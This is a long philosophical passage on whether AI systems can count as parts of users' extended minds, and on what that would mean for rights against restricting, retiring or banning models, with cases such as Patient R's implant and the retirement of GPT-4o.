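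Heinrichs objects that the strong version leaves out a premise. Altering a part of the mind outside the head is as bad as altering the brain only if everything that contributes to a mind has the same moral value, which he doubts. A programmable mouse with extra buttons may help a gamer keep up with someone thirty years younger, but nobody thinks the mouse deserves as much protection as the gamer's brain. *The Extended Mind, Ethical Parity and the Replaceability Criterion* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, adds that parts of the brain differ in value too, since losing a single neuron hardly matters.

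The argument about AI can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only that the right cover every part of the mind, not that every part have equal value. Heinrichs finds it plausible that everything that makes up a person's mental life deserves some protection, and denies only that it all deserves the same protection. In Thomson's terms, a right could cover both Otto's notebook and his brain but be far more stringent over the brain.

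Parity can also justify protecting brains less instead of protecting tools more. Levy used the principle to defend drugs and devices that enhance the brain, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains. People don't object in principle to improving their thinking with a better phone, so he argued that they shouldn't object in principle to improving it with a pill. By similar reasoning, someone who thinks governments may freely regulate phones and software could conclude that governments may regulate brains more freely than we suppose. The principle requires only that we treat brains and tools consistently, so a defender of AI use needs a separate reason to protect tools more.

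In a later talk, Levy defends parity by arguing that interventions in a mind should be judged by their effects on the person, and that the means are morally irrelevant. He is replying to Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who hold that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so produce states the person has less control over. If Levy is right, a restriction on AI is only as serious as its effects on the user. Someone who switches to an equally good system within the hour has little ground for complaint, even if the old system was part of their mind.

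### Damage to a device as assault

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos (2016) argue that if laptops and phones can be parts of a person's thinking, then law and ethics should count intentional harm to a properly integrated device as a personal assault. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), Clowes, Smart and Heersmink take this to mean that deliberately destroying a phone integrated in this way could be as abhorrent as attacking someone's brain.

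Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, reaches a similar conclusion from existing legal doctrine. Under the doctrine of extended personality, some objects are so closely connected with a person's body that interfering with them counts as interfering with the person. Chatterjee argues that some objects are integrated with our thinking much as clothing or eyeglasses are with our bodies, and that the doctrine should cover them too. Unlawfully damaging one would then resemble battery (wrongful physical contact) or false imprisonment. Using the information in it without permission would resemble coercion or forced self-incrimination, a comparison that bears on police searches of phones.

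Palermos (2026) develops these ideas at book length in *Cyborg Rights*, with separate chapters on mental privacy, mental integrity and assault. In a passage that Capriati quotes, he reasons that "if artefacts extend minds, they also extend persons", so intentionally damaging them is assault. He also worries about people who gain access to a device without breaking it, since they could inspect its owner's mind in detail and manipulate it. According to New Books Network's summary of *Cyborg Rights*, he considers protections that go as far as making such access technologically impossible. The strongest protection would suit a notebook or a local model better than a hosted assistant, because the company that runs the assistant usually has to process the user's messages to answer them.

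Smashing someone's phone or breaking into their account is usually wrong already. These proposals would mainly reclassify it from an offence against property or privacy to an offence against the person. Chatterjee's comparison with battery applies to unlawful damage, and Carter and Palermos are concerned with intentional harm, but a legislature that restricts an AI model makes the law and usually doesn't intend to harm anyone's device. A country could therefore treat phone-smashing as assault and still restrict AI models as it liked. To challenge such a restriction, a user needs a right that also binds lawmakers.

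### How the thesis widens the right to mental integrity

The right to mental integrity is a better candidate, since several human rights treaties already protect it in some form. Tesink and colleagues ask what this right would protect if the extended mind thesis were true, without arguing that it is true. They stress that the thesis would change what an existing right covers rather than give anyone a new right, much as a new survey might show that a landowner's right against trespass covers a strip of land everyone had thought was public.

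Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The right protects people against interference with their minds to which they have not consented.
2. Such interference includes, at a minimum, deliberately changing someone's mental states by physically altering whatever realises those states.
3. If the extended mind thesis is true, things outside the brain can help to realise mental states.

It follows that deliberately altering those things without the person's consent can infringe the right.

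Suppose Otto mentions that he wants to visit the museum, and someone then tears the page with its address out of his notebook. Suppose also that someone uses a chemical to alter the circuits in Inga's brain that store her memory of the address. If the thesis is true, both have lost a belief about where the museum is because someone destroyed its physical basis. Tesink and colleagues conclude that if altering Inga's brain infringes her mental integrity, tearing out the page infringes Otto's, provided the intentions are the same and the notebook is part of his mind.

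The two cases still differ. The attack on Inga also interferes with her body, which Tesink and colleagues place under a separate right to bodily integrity. Otto may notice a torn edge and realise that something is missing, whereas Inga may have no sign that she ever knew the address. These differences make what happened to Inga worse, but they do not show that Otto's mind was unaffected. Someone who still feels that Otto has lost only a piece of paper probably doubts that the page was part of his mind, and so doubts premise 1.

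The reasoning is easier to challenge where it assumes that the right protects the mind wherever the mind is. Some definitions mention the brain explicitly. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, for example, want protection against unauthorised changes to a person's "neural computation", which would not cover Otto's notebook because it has no neurons. Tesink and colleagues think such wording reflects an unexamined assumption that the mind is in the brain. But someone could consistently accept that the mind extends further and still choose to protect the brain in particular, because they believe brain interventions are especially dangerous.

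The choice between the wide and narrow readings depends on what the right is for. If it is meant to give people an inner refuge that no one else can enter, a notebook that anyone can pick up is a poor candidate for protection. Inglese and Lavazza, whom Tesink and colleagues cite, instead define mental integrity as the ability to form thoughts and intentions, make plans and carry them out without direct interference. They are writing about neurotechnology, but Otto loses the ability they describe when he loses his page. Defenders of the right have given both kinds of reason, so premise 2 is stronger for those who value the mind for what it enables people to do.

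The right also needs a limit on what counts as interference. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel, to whom Aas replies in *In defence of mental integrity*, object that such a right would demand too much, since people have no general duty to avoid influencing one another's minds. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny et al., 2023) offers one possible limit by interpreting the worry about brain devices as a worry about effects that bypass a person's rational control. On this reading, secretly changing an entry in Otto's notebook would be a clear case of interference, because he would act on the new entry without a chance to assess it. An announced restriction on an AI system would be a less clear case, because users would know about it and could decide how to respond.

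Tesink and colleagues also argue that the right could protect some devices as well as protect people from them. They describe a patient whose severe depression had not responded to several drugs. Surgeons implanted a device that monitored her brain activity and stimulated particular regions when it detected that symptoms were starting, and her symptoms improved substantially. Implanting such a device without consent would interfere with a patient's mind. But once the device and the brain have responded to each other for some time, the device may be part of the patient's mind, and removing it could then infringe the right. This may have happened to an epilepsy patient whose implant's manufacturer ran into financial trouble. The same reasoning would apply to any AI system that satisfies premise 1.

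### Prison

Prison takes people away from their phones and from much else that they think with. Tesink and colleagues argue that if some of these things are parts of a prisoner's mind, imprisonment could infringe mental integrity in the same way as a brain intervention. Some philosophers have discussed offering offenders brain interventions that might help to rehabilitate them, perhaps in exchange for a shorter sentence. The argument challenges a common objection to this idea, that such interventions threaten mental integrity more than prison does because prison affects the mind less directly.

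The usual argument that prison infringes the right is that it harms prisoners' mental health. On the extended view, such harm isn't required, because losing the devices already interferes with the mind. Further harm would only make the infringement more serious. Tesink and colleagues add that brain interventions might still be harder to justify overall, because they may also infringe the right to bodily integrity.

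A critic could argue that this consequence refutes premise 2. If a prison officer infringes someone's mental integrity by putting their phone in a locker, a teacher who collects phones before an exam may do so too. It is hard to believe that officials infringe such an important right thousands of times a day without anyone noticing. The example also stretches the idea of physically altering what realises a mental state, since the phone in the locker is physically unchanged.

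The number of infringements is not a serious problem, given Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Prison already infringes people's rights to move freely and to live with their families, and no one concludes that those rights do not exist. The state has to justify the infringements, and it often can. If mental integrity covers devices, a prison would also have to justify taking away Otto's notebook, which seems sensible. The example therefore shows how far the right would reach but does not refute the premise.

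However, a wider right gives less guidance about what is permissible. Most people think it would be extremely hard to justify altering someone's brain by force and quite easy to justify taking a prisoner's phone. If both acts infringe the same right, either most people are wrong about one of them or, more plausibly, the right is much more stringent in some cases than in others. An AI user who shows that a restriction infringes their mental integrity would then be entitled to a justification, but not necessarily one as strong as altering a brain would require.

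### Whether the person extends along with the mind

Buller (2025) argues in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis* that the processes most relevant to mental integrity are conscious ones that belong to the person as a whole. Clark and Chalmers's account extends only unconscious states beyond the head, such as a belief the person is not currently thinking about. Buller concludes that accepting the thesis may make people's mental integrity only slightly more vulnerable.

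But Inga's memory of the address is also unconscious until she recalls it, and altering it still seems to interfere with her mind. If this is because she will later need to recall it consciously, Otto will also need to read his page consciously. Buller's point is also weaker against Palermos's feedback criterion, whose best examples involve people consciously working something out with a device. The difference in consciousness may still justify protecting the brain more strongly, especially because damaging it can change what a person feels and perceives.

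According to Tesink and colleagues, Buller's earlier view was that minds can extend, but that the morally relevant notion of a person remains closely connected with the body and its sensations. On this view, a blind person's cane may arguably count as part of the body, because the person feels the pavement through it, but Otto feels nothing through his notebook. If Buller is right, Palermos cannot infer that persons extend from the claim that minds do, and damage to the notebook is not an assault on Otto. Buller's view has less effect on the right to mental integrity, which is a right over one's mind and so could cover Otto's notebook even if the notebook were not part of him as a person.

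A user who wants an AI system to be protected as part of their mind may also have to accept more responsibility for what it does. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to assess candidates, until it turns out that the system discriminates against some of them. If the system is only a tool, much of the blame seems to fall on its developer. But if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and she seems to be responsible for them.

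Capriati doubts that people would accept the legal consequences of Palermos's view. He asks whether the law should treat manipulating someone's mind through torture the same way as doing so by tampering with a device, and he suggests keeping the two separate. But torture is terrible largely because of the pain and fear it causes, and parity applies only when other things are equal. It would be fairer to compare painlessly erasing a memory with secretly deleting a note. The law can also put acts of very different seriousness in one category, since a shove and a severe beating can both be assaults.

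Capriati also argues that thoughts and stored data differ in kind. He imagines a climber caught on a mountain in the dark and cold. The climber's phone has recorded every step of the route up, but their memory of it is confused, so they might well choose to lose the memory rather than find the phone dead. Capriati infers that when people value their thoughts more than their data, it cannot be because thoughts are more useful. He suggests that they value thoughts partly because no one can put a thought fully into words, whereas the data on a phone are already in words, images or some other form that anyone can copy.

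This may explain why people fear mind-reading more than a search of their files. It is less relevant when someone destroys what another person thinks with, because the climber could need the data to get home even if it were easy to copy. Capriati treats the consequences of Palermos's view as a test of the extended mind thesis. But given the gap Heinrichs identifies, someone can accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and deny that it deserves the same protection as his brain. Capriati's examples therefore count against equal protection more than against the thesis.

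### Knowing which devices the right covers

A right imposes duties on other people, who need a way to know what those duties are. People can see where another person's body is, but whether a phone is part of its owner's mind depends on how the owner uses it. Clowes and colleagues imagine an employee of a cloud-computing company who wants to respect customers' extended minds. To find out which files are parts of those minds, the employee would have to monitor how customers use and trust the files, which would invade the privacy the right is supposed to protect.

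Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind is extended should have access to the material that extends it. Clowes and colleagues reply that this doesn't work for shared resources. Their example is a system that helps users remember facts about works of art by drawing on DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. Giving each user a private copy would keep nothing secret, since the original is public, and it would lose the public scrutiny that helps people find and correct errors.

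A hosted AI model raises the same problem when its developer wants to change it. If the model itself were part of many users' minds, and each user had a right against changes made without their consent, correcting a fault would infringe the rights of everyone who had not agreed. This is a reason to limit the right to what belongs to one user, such as the running conversation and saved memories, which also best meet the feedback criterion.

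Lawmakers also cannot examine every user's habits before they write a general rule. They could presume that all devices of a certain kind are covered, which would protect many that are not part of anyone's mind, or they could leave each user to prove a claim. Courts often settle facts about individuals, such as whether someone consented, so the difficulty does not defeat the right. But a user will find it easier to challenge the police for seizing a particular laptop than to challenge a rule that applies to millions of people.

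### Replaceable parts

DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, reject the strong version of Levy's principle and rewrite the weak one so that it compares only alterations with similar functions. IEET describes the differences they see between memory in the brain and memory in a device. Memories in the brain change as people recall them and influence what people perceive and want, while a notebook entry stays the same. Internal memory also shapes conscious experience more directly. A device is easier to replace. Someone whose phone is destroyed can buy another and store new information in it, but the patient HM, who lost part of his hippocampus in surgery in the 1950s, could never form new long-term memories of facts.

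Whether replaceability separates memory in the head from memory in a notebook depends on which losses we compare. HM lost part of the brain that forms memories, while Otto lost one page. If Inga forgets only the museum's address, she can learn it again about as easily as Otto can write it down again, so replaceability does not separate their cases. It does separate the notebook from the hippocampus, since Otto can buy another notebook and keep writing. But he may have no other copy of what he wrote over the years, and losing that would matter much more to him than losing the paper.

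Heinrichs makes replaceability central to his account of moral value. He distinguishes replacing something in the middle of a task from replacing it in the long term. A blind person can buy another cane, but someone who steals the cane while its owner is walking home still does serious harm. For the long term, Heinrichs sorts outside aids by what could take their place:

- If the brain could do the job alone, the aid is a mere tool, like pencil and paper for adding sums.
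- If only another outside aid could do the job, it is a cognitive support. He puts Otto's notebook here, because photographs or tattoos could serve the same purpose.
- If nothing else could do the job, the aid is the best candidate for a part of the mind. His example is an imagined hearing implant, fitted early in life, that doctors cannot later replace.

Heinrichs thinks harming such an implant would be nearly as serious as harming the ear's own cochlea. It would be slightly less serious because natural parts also have the protection owed to a person's body, and because he thinks an outside aid has value only through the person it serves. This second reason doesn't rule out Otto having a right over his notebook, since the right would belong to Otto, and Heinrichs accepts that an outside aid can be extremely valuable.

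By this classification, most AI systems are tools or supports, because users can usually switch to another system or do the work themselves. But Heinrichs uses replaceability partly to decide what belongs to the mind. If we grant premise 1, replaceability affects only how serious the interference is. Philosophical Disquisitions considers the television series *Altered Carbon*, in which people store their minds on devices and can move to new bodies, so the death of a body is often just an inconvenience. The blog accepts that harming a part is less wrong when the part is easier to replace, but denies that it ever stops being wrong.

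If this is right, premise 2 holds in a weaker form. The right covers the parts of a person's mind outside the head, but it is less stringent for parts that are easy to replace. Overriding it still requires a reason, but a modest one may be enough. Whoever overrides it may also owe the user something, as the person who broke open Thomson's box owed its owner. For someone who loses an AI system, this might mean advance notice or help moving saved material to another system.

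Some losses remain even when a replacement works just as well. Philosophical Disquisitions contrasts a fork, which any similar fork can replace, with a beloved pet, which no other animal can. The blog leans toward seeing parts of the mind as more like forks, because they matter for what they enable a person to do. A user who is attached to a particular assistant may disagree. But people also become attached to things that are not parts of their minds, such as pets and houses, so a complaint based on attachment does not depend on the extended mind thesis.

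How easily a user can replace a system also depends on the restriction. Heinrichs means replacement with what is available now, and a law can change what is available. If a thief takes a laptop with an open-weight model on it, the owner can buy another laptop and install a backup copy. A law against running that model makes the backup useless too, and a law against all models above some level of capability also removes the closest substitutes. The user then loses whatever they could do with the banned model but not with the best one still allowed. That may be very little for someone who edits letters and a great deal for someone whose research depends on the most capable models.

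## Losing an AI system in use and being refused a new one

Some restrictions take away an AI system that a person already uses, while others deny them one they have never had. Premise 3 says that the restriction interferes with the person's mind by acting on the system. This premise is much easier to defend for systems already in use, because a system can hardly be part of someone's mind before they have it. Even then, a company that closes a service may reply that it has only stopped helping people, which is not interference.

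### Carter's two interests

Carter holds that people have an interest in surroundings that support their thinking and, if their minds have extended, in what happens to the external parts. The interest in support is limited, because Carter denies that thinking more always makes a life go better. Repeatedly going over distressing thoughts is a cognitive process, for example, but most people would be worse off in surroundings that helped them do it. Carter has dyspraxia, which makes it hard to picture directions or the layout of a building, but expects little benefit from improving that ability. Better concentration would help far more, because things Carter values depend on it. So one person may have a strong interest in a new AI system while another has none.

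The other interest Carter describes is in "extended mental authenticity". Following the philosopher John Christman, Carter counts part of a person's mental life as authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection in a variety of circumstances. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a preference for strawberry ice cream that they would repudiate in this way. The preference does no obvious harm, but Carter thinks it still threatens something the person values about who they are. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he has the same kind of interest in it, which gives him reason to want to keep it and to want nobody to fill it with entries he would disown.

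Carter finds that people have no general interest in forming new extensions. Extensions make people vulnerable, since a thief can take a phone but the skull protects the brain. Where a new extension improves someone's life, the interest in support already explains why. Otto is better off with a notebook because he wants to remember addresses, and he would be better off even if the notebook never became part of his mind. Carter also discusses an episode of *Black Mirror* in which most people have implants that record everything they see and hear. A man who suspects his wife of an affair replays his recordings obsessively, then cuts out his implant. In Carter's view, he destroys part of his own mind in his own interests. People in that world may have had no interest in getting the implant, but once they had it, they had an interest in nobody tampering with it.

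Someone refused a new AI system may therefore miss out on valuable support, but they do not lose part of their mind. A critic could answer that preventing part of a mind from developing can also interfere with it. Depriving a baby of the nutrition its brain needs harms the child's mind, even though the parts that fail to grow never existed. But the baby's brain would have developed normally with proper care, whereas restricting a model that an adult has never used does not interrupt any comparable development.

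Carter counts both of these interests among people's core interests, along with life and physical security, and so always gives them fairly substantial weight. How much they change a decision depends on the circumstances. For example, people with dementia may rely on the layout of their homes to remember things, and UK authorities sometimes move them into care by force. Carter does not rule out such moves, but would require a strong justification and strict checks on the people who decide.

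### When a restriction interferes

On Tesink and colleagues' minimal account, someone interferes with a mental state by physically altering whatever realises it. This clearly covers deleting a model from a user's computer, but it is less clear that it covers suspending an account whose contents the company keeps. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) proposes a fuller account, on which the right protects people against significant influences on their minds that bypass their reasoning and cause mental harm without their consent to the influence. The harm may be a feeling, such as distress, or the loss of an ability.

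Companies usually announce that they are withdrawing a model, but the withdrawal can still bypass users' reasoning because the announcement and the loss are separate events. If someone warns Otto that they will tear a page out of his notebook at noon, he can copy the address first. If he doesn't, he loses the belief without anyone having given him a reason to give it up. Cassinadri draws on Adam Carter, Palermos's co-author, who holds that someone can eradicate another person's attitude either by eliminating it or by blocking its usual effects. An account suspension could block a user's extended beliefs in the second way while leaving every file intact.

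The loss also has to be large enough. Cassinadri imagines a spy who takes away the device a patient uses to adjust a brain stimulator. A short deprivation interferes with the patient's control over their own mind but causes no mental harm. If it continues, it also infringes their mental integrity, because they lose something important to their well-being. A day's outage of an AI system differs from a permanent suspension in a similar way.

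When a developer makes a model refuse a new kind of request, the change may be trivial for most users but serious for the few who relied on the model for those requests. Thomas Douglas has proposed judging an interference by how many mental states it affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is. Cassinadri notes that critics find this threshold hard to apply. It would be especially hard for a developer to apply to millions of users.

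### Patient R and the retirement of GPT-4o

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman known in the literature as Patient R, is the best-documented case of someone losing a device that may have been part of her mind. According to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she had had severe epilepsy since early childhood, and no treatment had controlled it. At 49, she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista. Electrodes read her brain activity, and the system warned her when a seizure was likely, which gave her time to take a drug. She had been having about three seizures a month, but during the two-year trial she had none and was able to drive.

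NeuroVista then ran out of money. The implant's battery lasted three years, so it could not stay in her head. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage, but she had to have it removed. Her seizures returned. In interviews over six years, she told Gilbert, Ienca and Cook that the implant "was a part of me," and their paper, *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), reported lasting trauma from the removal.

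This is one person's testimony, and other people in the trial reacted differently. *Embodiment and Estrangement* and later papers draw on interviews with six participants. According to *Narrative Devices*, the interviewers concluded that only two of them had experienced a change in their sense of self. *Embodiment and Estrangement* places those two at opposite extremes. One felt that the device had become part of her. The other seems to be the woman Cassinadri calls Patient S, who had previously pretended that her epilepsy did not exist. The same kind of device made her feel sick all the time and not in control of what she did.

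Both women's devices continuously read their brain activity and influenced what they did next, so the two cases fit Palermos's feedback criterion about equally well. Authenticity, which interests Carter, helps explain why only Patient R had a strong reason to want to keep her device. Cassinadri concludes that the right should cover a device only if it extends the person's self as well as their mind, which requires that the person experience it as part of who they are. On this view, a user who resents an AI system but cannot work without it would have no such right to keep it.

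Cassinadri lists several harms to Leggett. Her seizures came back, she suffered distress, and her view of herself as someone able to plan and decide broke down. She also lost the device and the abilities it gave her. Only the claim that the device was part of her mind depends on the extended mind thesis. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) therefore argue in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* that the people who ran and funded the trial had a duty to provide for the implant's maintenance whether it was part of her mind or only supported it. They think the duty is stricter if the implant was part of her mind.

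GPT-4o's users had less at stake. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now had the warmth and the help with creative ideas that some users had missed. At that time it made no change to its API, the interface software developers use to access its models.

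Bye and Kuhlmann's estimate that 800,000 people were affected does not show how many of them had an extended mind to lose. Choosing a model every day satisfies the condition of constant use, but it does not show whether the person trusted the model appropriately or worked through problems with it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users began building their own versions before the retirement, and includes a psychologist's explanation of why people found it hard to let go. This is good evidence that those users valued GPT-4o, but attachment alone does not make something part of a mind.

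Leggett had nothing to switch to and faced danger without her implant. A GPT-4o user kept their account and could switch to a newer model, though it might answer differently. NeuroVista could not pay to continue, whereas OpenAI had already shown that it could keep the model running and chose to concentrate on models more people used. Carter considers a similar explanation for LG's decision to end software upgrades and calls it perfectly reasonable, but adds that having few fellow users does not reduce what each remaining user loses.

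### What happens when people lose AI help

Researchers have begun to measure how losing AI help affects people's work. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access.

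A later analysis by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. These mixed results make the earlier 50 percent figure a poor measure of how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. The service was also only four months old when the ban began, so few people can have built their working habits around it. A similar ban now might have much larger effects.

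*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. While practising mathematics, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutoring version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

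*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than the introduction of AI may have caused part of the fall.

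None of these early results shows that an AI system was part of anyone's mind. The pupils and probably the doctors did worse because using AI affected the skills in their own heads. The tutoring group is a particular problem for any argument that infers extension from dependence, because those pupils received the most help yet suffered no measurable harm when it stopped. The Italian programmers' losses are equally consistent with AI having merely supported their thinking. Their quick recovery wouldn't disprove extension either, since people sometimes recover from a brain injury as other parts of the brain take over. Studies of withdrawal are more useful for premise 4, because they can show how much a restriction harms people.

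### Becoming dependent quickly

If losing a system in use is worse than never having it, people might gain a right to keep it by quickly becoming dependent on it. Someone who expects a ban next month could start using the model for everything today. A developer could encourage this dependence, because a ban might then interfere with the minds of more users.

Depending on an AI system is not enough to make it part of a person's mind. The person also needs time to learn when to trust it. The patient in *Embodiment and Estrangement* who came to identify with her implant recalled that it was "like an alien at first". Still, some people could probably meet the conditions for extension within weeks, and requiring a year would be arbitrary.

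But rights over the body can also begin quickly. Someone who receives a pacemaker in the morning has a right by the afternoon that nobody remove it, and no one thinks this gives people too much power to create rights. The right seems harmless because others only have to leave the pacemaker alone. Rapid dependence on AI is a more serious problem when the user also wants a company to keep a system running or the public to accept a risk from its use.

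How a person came to depend on the system can affect how strong their claim is. Someone who adopts a model after the government has announced a ban knows the risk and could have chosen something else. They still suffer a loss when the ban takes effect, but they have less reason to complain, like someone who builds a house on the planned route of a motorway. Someone who relied on the model for years before anyone proposed a ban has a stronger claim. This reasoning applies less well to children and to people using a product designed to hook them.

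The difference between old and new users also gives regulators a reason to act early. A limit imposed before a model's release interferes with no one's extended mind, but the same limit imposed two years later may interfere with many people's. However, regulators know least about a model before its release. If they wait, warning users at release that access is temporary could reduce the interference from a later limit, although some users will still come to depend on the model.

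### Minds on rented servers

On the extended view, something is part of a mind because of the role it plays, so part of someone's mind could run on a company's server. Autonomy describes a person with a phone contract as paying monthly rent for access to part of their mind, and asks what it means that this part contains advertisements. Carter similarly argues that a home may be part of a tenant's mind if the tenant relies on it deeply enough, even though the landlord owns it.

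Ownership makes more difference to what the user can demand. The legal scholars Quigley and Ayihongbe ask who should own or control the software in implanted medical devices, and whether damage to a prosthesis connected to the nervous system counts as injury or property damage. British guidance from 1983 makes an implant the property of the person who receives it, even after removal, according to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Ownership of removed orthopaedic implants*. That rule suits an artificial hip, but it would have helped Leggett much less, because she would have owned a device whose battery was about to run out and whose maker no longer existed.

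Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) describes a person who wakes to find that music lovers have connected a famous violinist to the person's kidneys, because nothing else will keep him alive. Thomson argues that the violinist's right to life doesn't give him a right to use another person's kidneys. By the same reasoning, a user could have a right over their extended mind without having a right to make a company pay for the servers that run it.

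The comparison is imperfect because the music lovers kidnapped the person whose kidneys they used. An AI company invites people to use its product, often charges them, and may add memory features that make the product harder to leave. It therefore has more responsibility for its users than a stranger would. The people who ran Leggett's trial were in a similar position. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, explain that sponsors and researchers have no legal duty to maintain an implant after a trial unless the trial agreement includes one, and agreements usually don't. But international guidelines on medical research ask sponsors and researchers to plan for participants' continued access to helpful treatments. A company that invites reliance may likewise owe its users something, though that duty would come from its dealings with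 them, not from the right against interference alone.

A government that forbids a service cannot rely on the objection about expense. If the company is willing to continue and the customer is willing to pay, the customer claims only a negative right against government interference. The same is true when a court orders a company to suspend an account. Under premise 3, users therefore have a stronger complaint against a public authority that bans a model than against a company that retires the same model to save money, even though their loss is the same. The authority may have better reasons for its decision, but those reasons fall under premise 4.

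### What a provider might owe

A provider that is entitled to stop running a model can still owe its users care in how it stops. Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had fifteen days between the announcement and the retirement, on top of whatever warning they took from the first removal. Two weeks may be enough for someone who used the model to polish emails, but not for someone who had organised a long project around it. OpenAI gives some customers more time. According to its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they finish current projects. An individual who thinks with a model every day has much the same need.

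Users should also be able to take their data with them. The running conversation and saved memories are the parts of an AI system most likely to count as part of a user's mind. Both are text, so a company can hand them over cheaply and another model can read them. Researchers seem to have given this part of the loss little attention. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* found no study of the legal questions about data raised by removing a brain implant.

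Exporting data doesn't preserve the way a particular model responded. A company could help by offering controls that reproduce some of the old style, as OpenAI did with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, or by keeping the model available to anyone who pays the full cost of running it. If users offered to pay that cost, a company that still refused would need a reason other than expense. The company could also publish the weights, but it could not take them back if the model later proved dangerous.

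Carter doubts that regulating withdrawals and compensating users would be enough, because companies would still have power over something central to who their customers are. Carter suggests that justice may require public ownership of the servers. Autonomy favours public funding for AI systems that people run on their own machines, and raises the possibility of a public AI agency. Public servers would protect users from a company's commercial decisions, but the government could still withdraw a system. A local copy protects users from withdrawal by either a company or the government, unless running it is banned.

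### The four test cases

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, taking it or altering it without his knowledge interferes with his mind. A shop that stops selling that brand does not interfere with him, even if he had hoped to buy another, because the notebook he already has still works.

An open-weight model on the user's own machine is similar. If it meets the conditions of premise 1, seizing the computer, deleting the files or forbidding the user to run them can interfere with the user's mind. A ban on running the files leaves them intact but stops the user from using them as before. If the developer merely stops distributing the model, existing users lose nothing, but people who have not yet downloaded it miss the chance to start using it.

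For the hosted assistant, it matters who ends the service and why. A law that forces a company to cut off users it would otherwise serve can interfere with their minds, and so can permanently suspending one person's account. When a company retires a model because it no longer wants to pay for it, premise 3 is doubtful, and users are more likely to have a claim to advance notice, their data and time to adjust than to the model itself. Deleting a user's saved memories would be harder to defend, since the company could keep them at little cost or give the user a copy for even less.

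Someone who is refused access to a restricted model they have never used has not lost part of their mind. The same is true if they used an earlier version that still works. They may still have a serious complaint, because Carter's interest in support can be strong for a researcher whose work depends on the best available tools. Autonomy also warns of a two-tier society in which only some people have highly capable aids to thought. But both complaints would be just as strong if the extended mind thesis were false.

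## Cognitive liberty and freedom of thought without the extended mind

Someone refused access to a restricted AI model can object that other people are deciding how they may think, even if the model isn't part of their mind. Supporters of cognitive liberty base this objection on a claimed right to self-determination over one's own mind, which some of them extend to using technologies that change how one thinks. The claim concerns who decides, so it doesn't depend on whether the technology is part of the user's mind, and a user who makes it doesn't need premise 1.

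Freedom of thought, which human rights treaties already guarantee, offers another argument that does not depend on the extended mind. It is easily confused with cognitive liberty, and a report by UNESCO's bioethics committee (2021) has a section titled "Freedom of thought is not cognitive liberty". Freedom of thought mainly stops others from prying into, punishing or altering people's thoughts, while broader versions of cognitive liberty also let people alter their own.

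### From drug policy to neurotechnology

Cognitive liberty began largely as an argument against US drug law. Richard Glen Boire's *On Cognitive Liberty* describes the war on drugs as a war on mental states and compares it to the censorship of books. When the Catholic Church abandoned its index of forbidden books in 1966, the list had over 4,000 entries. Four years later, the US government put 17 hallucinogens on its own list of prohibited substances. Boire points out that the censors cared about the ideas in the books, and he thinks drug laws likewise target the states of mind that the chemicals produce.

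Boire's legal argument is that free speech means little if a government can control the thinking that comes before it. He relies partly on *Bee v. Greaves* (1984), a federal appeals case about a man forced to take an antipsychotic drug while awaiting trial. The court held that protecting the communication of ideas implies protecting "the capacity to produce ideas". The man wanted to refuse a drug, but Boire infers that people also have a right to take the drugs they want. That is a further step, because someone can oppose forced medication without thinking that everyone may take any drug they like. An argument for a right to use AI needs the same step from a right to refuse something to a right to use it.

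Boire also argues that people who have never taken a prohibited drug cannot know what the law is denying them, because the best evidence of the drug's value is the experience of taking it. People who are not approved to use a restricted AI model have a milder version of this problem. They cannot say exactly what they would think or discover by using it, but they can read test results and see what approved users have done with it.

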